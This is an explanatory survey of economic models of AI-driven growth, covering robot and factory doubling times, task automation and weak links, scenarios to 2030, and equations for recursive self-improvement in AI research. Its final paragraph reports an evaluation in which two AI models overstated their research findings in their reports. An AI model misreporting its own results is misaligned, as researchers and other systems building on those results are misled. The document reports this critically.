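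To replace the workers, Binder added one industry that makes robots and another that sells computing. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four people. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130. The second figure is based on the same guess about the brain as Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, and the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. But when Binder made both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the model economy still doubled in just over two years, because robots and chips are a small part of what a growing industrial economy has to build. Most of it is machinery, metal, buildings and power plants.

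His final estimates, which allow for costlier mining and for construction delays, give a doubling time of 14 months if plants run as hard as they could in an emergency, and nine months if they never stop. Less detailed tables for other rich countries give similar results.

These are maximum rates, with nothing left over for people to enjoy. To allow for consumption, Binder used a more general version of Hanson's rule:

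growth = (maximum rate − discount rate) ÷ η

Here η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Patient people reinvest almost everything if η is 1, the value Hanson used, and about half if it is 2. Published estimates mostly lie between 1 and 2. With an illustrative choice of values, the doubling times lengthen to 2.2 years and 1.2 years. Competition could push saving back up. If two equal countries could both grow at the maximum rate, but one reinvested everything and the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the other's production after two years.

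A commenter on the post asked who would buy all this output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. In the fastest-growing economy, factory owners would buy most of it, because it is mostly equipment for other factories. That makes rapid growth physically possible without consumer demand, but it doesn't explain why the owners would want it. They might be investing for much greater consumption later, or trying to outbuild a rival. Without either motive, they would have little reason to keep doubling output.

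The United States, like the example economy with too much steel, also has the wrong mix of industries to start growing at this rate. It has plenty of shops and offices but too few machine tools. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) models the changeover, and in that model electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

### Energy and minerals

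Oil is the resource most likely to run short. Binder estimates that building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Running the economy on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. That may be optimistic for solar power. One commenter objected that four hours of battery storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive.

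Metals are a smaller problem at first. Copper is the hardest case, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much again. Miners have already used up the best ore, and the average grade has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%. In Chile, a 25% fall in grade over ten years coincided with a 46% rise in energy use. In an economy five times the present size, Binder expects copper mining to need twice as much capital per tonne. At ten times the present size, ores would approach the grade below which copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and the energy needed to extract it jumps at least a hundredfold.

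Mining is only about 1% of US output, so it can become much more expensive before it slows growth much. Realistic cost increases for all the main metals lengthen the doubling time by about a week. Manufacturers can also replace copper with aluminium in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable has to be thicker, but it weighs half as much. So minerals could well stop growth after several doublings, but they would hardly delay the first two.

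### Construction time

Delays cost more the faster an economy grows, because whatever is tied up in an unfinished building could have been multiplying elsewhere. In a growing economy, a delay raises the effective cost of capital goods by a factor of

e^(growth rate × delay)

At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the economy doubles in about ten months, a three-month delay adds 22% to the cost, and a two-year delay makes the cost five times as high. The higher cost slows growth, which makes the delay less costly, until growth settles at a lower rate.

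The relevant delay is about half the construction time, since builders spend the money gradually. Binder allows six months for structures, which corresponds to a year of building. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the usual time as 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more for comparable projects in most Western countries. Binder's assumption therefore fits China today. It would fit the United States only if robots and AI planning sped up construction there, or if firms converted existing car plants, which can take as little as six months.

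### Chip plants and robot joints

The objection about chip plants is harder to settle with these tables. Another commenter thought that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that extra investment can make up for long lead times. But he had not studied the industry in detail, and he conceded that one of his larger sectors could hide a bottleneck. This is a serious gap, because a sector average can hide a single slow process, and one such process was enough to hold everything back in the robot and steel example.

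Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold doubles every nine months, but part of this comes from better chips. After removing the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, the value of the chips sold grows roughly 70% a year, doubling every 16 months. That is close to the pace needed, but it may be harder to sustain once AI chips can no longer take over factory space from other kinds of chips.

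Robot production starts from a very low base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That number doubles every six months, but most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of industrial arms, at 570,000 a year, takes about eight years to double. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

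Factories can expand much faster when demand suddenly jumps, as it does in wars. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. American and European production of artillery shells was flat before the invasion of Ukraine and grew 1.7-fold a year after it. From cases like these and from the supply of parts, Denain and Rivière conclude that if capable robots created a surge in demand at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If each did the work of four people, 10 million robots would add the equivalent of about a quarter of the US workforce every year. The estimate assumes that people run the expansion and leaves out robots that build robots, which would speed up growth after the first few waves of robots.

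Once machines can do all the work, none of these obstacles keeps the doubling time anywhere near the present 23 years. A forecast of slow growth doesn't necessarily imply that full automation won't happen, although Binder concludes that it does. His calculation starts after full automation and measures physical output, while most forecasts concern GDP over a particular period. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are extremely optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

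## Automating the economy task by task: how the remaining human work limits growth

Binder's doubling times of a year or two apply once machines can do every job. Until then, people will still do some of the work, and growth will depend on how much the economy needs the work that only people can do. Hanson combined his job types with an elasticity of substitution of one. In models with a lower elasticity, growth is much slower until automation is nearly complete.

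### Output as an average of many tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, described an economy that needs a great many tasks. Workers do the tasks nobody has automated, and capital does the others. Output is a kind of average of the amounts done:

Y = A × (average of X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here X is the amount done of each task, and ρ is a negative number that sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula becomes the harmonic mean, which also gives a car's average speed over equal distances driven at different speeds. If a car travelling at a steady speed could cover half the distance instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so its average speed would only double.

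The same thing happens to output. Suppose people do every task at first and output is 1. Machines then take over half the tasks and can do them in unlimited amounts. If the displaced workers do no other work, output rises to 2. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has twice as many people, and output rises to 4. The table continues the calculation, and its last column gives growth in a year when machines take over one more percentage point of tasks and the displaced workers move.

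| Tasks done by machines | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move | Growth from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 4% |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 23% |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 56% |
| 98% | 50 | 2,500 | 300% |

Output quadruples whenever the human share of tasks halves, whether it falls from 100% to 50% or from 4% to 2%. If machines took over one percentage point of tasks a year, annual growth would take fifty years to rise from 2% to 4%. Forty years later it would be 23%, and it would pass 50% within another five years.

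Real machines are limited in number. With K machines, L workers and a share β of tasks automated, the same formula becomes

Y = A ÷ (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

If the machines can do ten times as much work as the whole workforce, output is 3.6 at 50% automation and 11 at 90%. Unlimited machines would raise output by only a tenth at 50% automation, where people are the bottleneck, but ninefold at 90%, where machines are. When β reaches 1, the term for people disappears and output is proportional to K. Growth then depends on how quickly factories can build more machines, as in von Neumann's model.

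### Why past automation did not speed up growth

Steam engines, electric motors and computers took over one task after another while US output per person kept growing at about 2% a year. This fits poorly with an earlier model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which has an elasticity of one. In that model, more automation always brings faster growth and a larger share of income for capital, but neither happened for most of the twentieth century.

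A low elasticity removes the contradiction. Automation gives machines more tasks, which raises capital's share of income. But machine-made goods also get cheaper, and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so they spend a smaller share of their income on them. Economists call this second effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Farming is the usual example, since its productivity has risen enormously while its share of GDP has fallen towards zero.

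Aghion and colleagues showed that the two effects can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a constant rate. In their example, capital's share of income levels off at about a third, so people still earn about two-thirds of all income even when they do only a tiny fraction of the tasks. Steady growth in the past is therefore compatible with a great deal of automation. Growth speeds up only if the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year rises.

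### Measuring the weak links

Stanford economists Charles Jones, who helped develop the 2017 model, and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure that fraction for the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

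They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Most of the estimates they cite for the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the figure for tasks should be lower because the capital-labour elasticity also includes firms' response to prices through automating more tasks. They support this choice with the share of US income that goes to owners of computers and other information technology. As expected with a low elasticity, that share fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew rapidly.

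No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

The two economists combined these estimates with official data and found that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. Most past growth came from moving work from people to machines. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

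ChatGPT's judgements are the least reliable part of this work, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge in their January 2026 draft. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Weak links also limit what a single spectacular advance can do. If machines start doing some group of tasks in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

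(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that went to those tasks beforehand and σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore make the country about 2% richer, and at 0.3 the gain would be less than 1%.

Tasks that people could do remotely on a computer matter far more. Jones and Tonetti assume that these make up half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited machine output in all of them would raise GDP by a little under a fifth if the displaced workers stayed idle. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs, and other capital stayed the same, the gain would be about 48%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether the displaced workers move into other jobs, and moving that many people would take years.

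The gain depends even more on the elasticity. With idle workers, the gain would be 238% at an elasticity of 0.75 and infinite at 1. Economists estimated these elasticities from ordinary changes in wages and machine prices, so applying them to unlimited machine output extrapolates far beyond the data.

### Two paths for growth

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which new ideas improve the machines and automation speeds up the search for ideas. They run the model with two rates of improvement.

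In the first run, machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without acceleration. The 2060 estimate was 19% in the January draft and 15% in Jones's slides from May 2026, but the effect is small for a generation on all three estimates.

In the second run, every machine improves as fast as computers have. The slides show growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. In the March version of the paper, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Infinite income is impossible, so something outside the equations would have to stop the acceleration. The dates are also rough, because this run already has growth of 4.7% in 2020, more than twice the real trend. Jones and Tonetti treat the two runs as extremes and expect something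 in between.

Another version of the model keeps 3% of tasks human forever. Possible examples include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. In the slow scenario, though, keeping these tasks human makes almost no difference for 75 years, so forecasters who expect that scenario don't need to know whether any tasks will stay human forever to project growth over that period.

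### Fast automation without full automation

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to their different views of weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu addressed the bottleneck objection in their 2023 review, three years before Jones and Tonetti's paper. Their case for explosive growth rested partly on how quickly firms could build machine labour. They added that output would rise enormously if machines took over many tasks quickly. This argument applies even if humans still do some tasks.

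They weighed these reasons against nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation and customers who prefer human service. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but concluded only that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, and that nobody should yet be very confident of it. They left open how strict regulation would be, how much physical bottlenecks would matter and how fast automation would go.

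A later model called GATE, which both men helped to build, estimates growth under partial automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in GATE can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

These results are compatible with the harmonic mean, where automating the first 30% of tasks only doubles output, even with unlimited machines. If output doubles within four years, it grows by nearly 20% a year. Partial automation can therefore produce very fast growth for a while, but growth then falls back unless machines keep taking over more tasks.

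How long it lasts depends on how fast the remaining human work shrinks. As long as capital's share of income is stable, and other sources of growth are small,

growth in output per worker ≈ fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − elasticity)

The table uses Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3. The first row is close to the American record since 1950.

| Growth in output per worker | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time to halve them |
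|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.7% | 42 years |
| 4.5% | 3% | 22 years |
| 10% | 6.5% | 10 years |
| 30% | 17% | 4 years |

Sustained growth of 10% would require automation at about four times its past pace, and growth of 30% at about ten times.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, predicts this kind of increase. It forecasts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. After that, the weak links would mostly be things like energy, and an elasticity describing how much the economy needs human work would no longer matter. The post also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many tasks.

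The logic is sound, but the forecast depends on the robots arriving on time. The post's evidence that they will is mostly rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, which it extends to physical work. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories would also need several years to build enough robots after a design succeeded.

The historical evidence is just as hard to interpret. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu points out that growth sped up with farming and again with industry, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. This catch-up growth shows that people can build and organise an economy at that speed. But those countries could copy technology and methods that already existed elsewhere, and a country at the frontier would have nobody to copy.

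### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a task model to work out what different rates of AI progress would mean for the United States by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the survey with Trammell, works for Anthropic. So does Jones, who took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee on 30 June, according to a note in the Chinese edition of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

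In the model, AI can affect only the tasks of cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers. It can't affect the tasks of construction workers, cleaners, drivers and everyone else, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can help with, how often people use it for them and how much it raises productivity when they do. To a first approximation,

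gain in overall productivity ≈ 0.6 × share of tasks within reach × share of those done with AI × gain on each

The 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the last term is a natural logarithm. Each scenario also sets how often AI does a task itself instead of helping a worker, and how many new human tasks appear for each task automated. The results are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
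|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI does the task outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
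| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2% and unemployment 3.8%. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when people could use AI for 14% of tasks and were using it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. With the typical answers as inputs, the model gave growth of 5.3%, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

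### How the extreme scenario reaches 15%

Much of the 15.4% comes from how quickly tasks are automated. The share of tasks done with AI follows an S-shaped curve, and the years up to 2030 fall on its steep part. In the extreme scenario, that share rises from about 17% to 30% during 2029. Machines take over about 14% of the remaining human tasks that year, roughly eight times the past rate that Jones and Tonetti measured.

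The 15.4% is therefore growth in one exceptional year, and the model cannot show how long growth at that rate would last. If AI were already doing all the cognitive work, automation would add no further growth until robots could take over physical jobs. Korinek and colleagues end the calculation in 2030 largely because they left robotics out.

The other main assumption is that the capital stock expands fairly easily, by 3% for each 1% rise in the rent that capital earns. In the extreme scenario, the stock is 56% larger than without AI, which is why GDP is 32% higher even though productivity is only 13% higher. The researchers acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a smaller response, but they chose the higher number because investors around the world finance AI computing and can build it in a year or two.

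| How easily capital expands | GDP in the extreme scenario | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per 1% rise in rent | +21% | −9% |
| 3% (the main case) | +32% | +10% |
| Without limit at the old rent | +43% | +30% |

All figures compare 2030 with the same year without AI. The main case requires an extraordinary amount of investment. The model's capital stock is worth about three and a half years of output, so making it 56% larger takes extra capital worth about two years of output, nearly all of it built after mid-2026. Americans would have to invest more than half a year's normal output every year on top of their usual investment, unless foreigners financed much of it. The equations do not account for whether anyone would save that much.

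Other omissions could make growth slower or faster. The model has no recessions or financial crises, and displaced workers do not weaken the economy by spending less. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, objects that studies of this kind rarely address what people would want the extra output for. But robots would raise growth, and so might AI research that speeds up further automation. Korinek and colleagues include faster research only in a weak form and say they probably underestimate its effect on growth.

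The scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will reveal how rapidly AI's abilities grow, how fast AI spreads and how much it raises productivity. These three trends should be easier to interpret than quarterly GDP.

### Moll and Imas: why double-digit growth is unlikely soon

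Moll and Imas published their case against double-digit growth in the same month. Their figure of 4% to 5% growth is a baseline, so they don't rule out faster growth.

Their first premise is that AI's abilities are already growing very rapidly and will continue to improve. They cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Because they already accept this progress, critics do not rebut them by listing what AI can do.

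The second premise is that AI's abilities do not turn directly into GDP. Moll and Imas argue that the economic forces behind GDP growth make double-digit rates unlikely even after an explosion in what AI can do. In the task model, for example, a machine that proves theorems or writes unlimited software adds little to output while the economy still needs people for most other work. This supports the premise as long as people do that work, but the model gives no reason to think they will still be doing it in 15 years.

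Third, they expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase Milton Friedman used about monetary policy. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Past technologies support the expectation of long lags. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, according to Jones's slides, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for them in an American desert. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, according to the survey figures in Korinek and colleagues. Lags could be shorter this time if AI can do much of the work of installing itself, such as rewriting a company's software, but it cannot similarly speed up every permit, contract or building site.

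They also note that even Anthropic's model produces double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. This supports their claim less than it seems to, because the three scenarios have no probabilities, so the fact that only one reaches 15% doesn't show how likely that outcome is. The model also stops in 2030, while their claim covers the next 10 to 15 years, when capable robots might arrive.

By the arithmetic above, even 4.5% growth requires automation at almost twice its past pace. Sustaining 10% growth for a decade requires the remaining human work to halve, and sustaining it for a second decade requires that work to halve again. Their case is therefore strong against sustained double-digit growth in the near future. It is weaker against a single year of growth above 10%, because a burst of automation could produce one while most human work remained.

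EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20%.

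## Automating research itself: when progress speeds up without limit and when it fades

In Jones and Tonetti's fast run, income becomes infinite before 2060 because machines help find the ideas that improve the machines. But progress in such a loop slows if each idea is much harder to find than the last, even while the machines doing the research get better. Economists compare the two effects using an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in economies with human researchers.

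### The research equation

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth, but if it is 0.5, doubling them raises growth by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half as much growth each time technology doubles.

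A constant number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower growth. To hold growth steady, a country has to keep adding researchers, and then

growth rate of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research effort

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. For the economy as a whole, it is low. In an interview with Epoch AI, Phil Trammell cited Bloom and colleagues' finding that over the last century research effort had to grow three times as fast as productivity, which puts r at about a third. He is not sure that ideas are getting harder to find that quickly, because firms may be spending more of their research budgets on taking customers from one another. That spending adds little to output, so in the data it looks the same as ideas getting harder to find.

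### Researchers made of software

Suppose now that AI does all the research and every researcher is a copy of the same program. The laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, C, and A is the efficiency of the software, measured by how much research one chip can do. An improvement that halves the computing each copy needs lets the laboratory run twice as many copies, so

R = C × A

Putting this into the research equation gives

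growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Better software raises growth by adding researchers (the λ in the exponent) and lowers it by using up the easier ideas (the β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means that r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, is above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this the central question about automated AI research. When r is above 1, each round of research adds more researchers than the next round needs.

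Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If running research in parallel causes no loss, λ is 1 and the factor becomes 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1.2 the factor is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.3 months and the third 4.8, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 4.6 years. The equation has no solution after that date, so something it leaves out must limit progress before then. At r = 0.8 each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing but never stops. If the first again takes six months, the second takes 7.1 months and the tenth more than two years.

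The table shows software efficiency as a multiple of its starting level, with a first doubling of six months in every column.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 3 | 21 | 64 | 590 |
| 4 | 40 | 256 | 236,000 |

After a year, the columns are so close that we could hardly distinguish them by measuring AI progress, so anyone who waits for conclusive data may learn the answer late.

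Duplication doesn't change the threshold for a given r, but it slows progress. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 1.2, the limit comes after 8.9 years.

### How close to the limit progress could get

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that efficiency could become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to produce its successor, shrinks towards zero. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, there is no such date, however large the improvement in each generation. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

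The effect of a minimum time per generation depends on its length. Suppose each generation doubles software efficiency. In the example with r = 1.2, the doubling time falls to one month after 3.8 years, when software is already about 47,000 times as efficient as at the start. A one-month minimum would remove the infinity but leave most of the acceleration in place. If training and testing a new system took at least three months, the acceleration would end after 2.3 years, with software 64 times as efficient as at the start.

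Ord also found a kind of growth that the usual equation leaves out. If the growth rate of A rose with the logarithm of A instead of with a power of A, progress would keep speeding up and efficiency would eventually exceed any exponential, but efficiency would still be finite at every date.

Trammell has a different objection, which is that the equation sets no limit on how much a large group of researchers can do at once. In his example, engineers brought in to improve an assembly line can achieve only so much in five minutes, however many there are. But he thinks leaving out this limit could mislead in either direction. People work badly in large groups partly because they communicate slowly, and a single artificial mind four times as large might do better than four employees.

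The model's researchers grow in number but not in ability, because A measures only efficiency. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more capable.

### When chips and output join the loop

A laboratory's computing power can grow, because AI can help design better chips and the money AI earns can buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these feedback loops in one model with several research sectors, where progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For AI, the links run between software, hardware and the wider economy. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research everywhere.

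A case with two sectors shows why this matters. Let AI do all the research on both software and chips, and let the number of AI researchers be proportional to software efficiency times chip performance. Then the research equations for the two sectors together give acceleration when

r for software + r for chips > 1

Software progress with an r of 0.6 would fade by itself, and so would chip design progress with the same r. Together they reach 1.2 and speed up, because each supplies the other with researchers. In general, one tabulates how strongly each sector's progress responds to every other sector's level, then computes the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of the loops. Growth is explosive if this value exceeds 1, meaning that the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

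Davidson and colleagues then ran a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in the other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. The six years start from complete automation of software research, which no laboratory has achieved. The result holds even if some tasks still need people, provided automation of those tasks advances fast enough.

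An earlier Forethought piece, which drew on mathematical work then under way by two of the same researchers, estimated the chance that each loop on its own would sustain acceleration at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower. New software can run on existing chips the same day, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first, and even Binder's fully automated factories would need about a year or more to double.

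### Estimates of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assembled most of what researchers know about the size of these effects. They measure returns to research by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both figures are very uncertain. Staff at leading AI laboratories have grown roughly two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year and are given a weight of one third, with two thirds for computing power, research effort triples every year.

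The table compares that tripling with the estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected. A model is more efficient if it needs less computing to reach a given level of ability.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Basic training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Basic training of the largest models | 0.8 |
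| 3-fold | Basic training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

So the evidence falls on both sides of the threshold, and what decides the answer is which estimate of past progress one believes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful model. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, objects that the standard equation treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead applies the task model from the previous section to research itself, with an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks.

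Research then speeds up without limit only if two conditions hold. AI has to get more efficient at the tasks it can already do, or the laboratory will spread its fixed computing power too thinly as it automates more tasks. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will limit overall progress. Each condition has its own version of r, and the smaller one determines whether progress speeds up without limit or fades. Research can speed up without limit in this model even though it never becomes fully automated. At an elasticity of 0.61, each halving of the human share of tasks raises the maximum amount of research the laboratory could do about sixfold.

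For the second condition, Tadepalli used the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes successfully 50% of the time, and it has doubled every four to seven months.

| Condition | Estimated r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency on automated tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Taking over human tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

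When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, progress sped up without limit in 49% of draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

These intervals imply very different dates. Suppose efficiency is what limits progress, the first doubling takes six months and there is no duplication. At 1.07, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 11 years, and at 2.52 after a year and a half. At 0.45 it never does, because each doubling takes more than twice as long as the one before. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else in the model would remove 24%. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten, the widest disagreement over any of the figures.

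### The dispute over computing power for experiments

AI researchers find better methods partly by training trial models, which takes a great deal of computing. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limited computing for experiments and a shortage of training data among the things that could slow software progress.

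The derivation above left this out because it assumed that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. The first table instead gives researchers a weight of one-third and computing a weight of two-thirds. If all of that computing is treated as experiments, doubling the researchers in a Cobb–Douglas function while experiments stay fixed raises research effort by 26%. Acceleration then requires r > 3, and no estimate in that table is close to 3.

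If experiments are even harder to replace, the loop ends sooner. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting weights, an infinite number of AI researchers could raise research effort by only 50%.

But if more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If that compute falls as fast as the compute needed to run an automated researcher, experiments keep pace with researchers, and r again needs to exceed only the original threshold of 1. The dispute is therefore largely about whether experiments stay useful as they use less compute. One estimate in the table puts software progress at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that is right, some of the best improvements may show their value only at large scale, and a laboratory can't discover those with small experiments.

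Direct evidence is scarce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who worked on the paper with Cunningham, earlier studied how AI laboratories shift between staff and computing when relative prices change, but the results were inconclusive. Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiments out, so his 49% is the chance of an explosion if experiments are no obstacle. Adding a scarce input that the laboratory can't do without would lower that estimate.

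Recent progress at AI laboratories doesn't settle the question either, because their computing power has been growing quickly throughout. A better test would be a year or so in which AI did much of the research at a laboratory that added no chips.

### Can models invent a training method?

All of this assumes that AI can do research as well as people. Epoch AI tried to test this assumption with InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye described in October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). The testers picked a recent human invention that the models had never seen, a training technique in which an AI system teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked models to invent something equally good and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments.

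OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their findings, which would be a serious problem in a laboratory where AI systems build on each other's results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior information about the human method, so they did not have to invent it.

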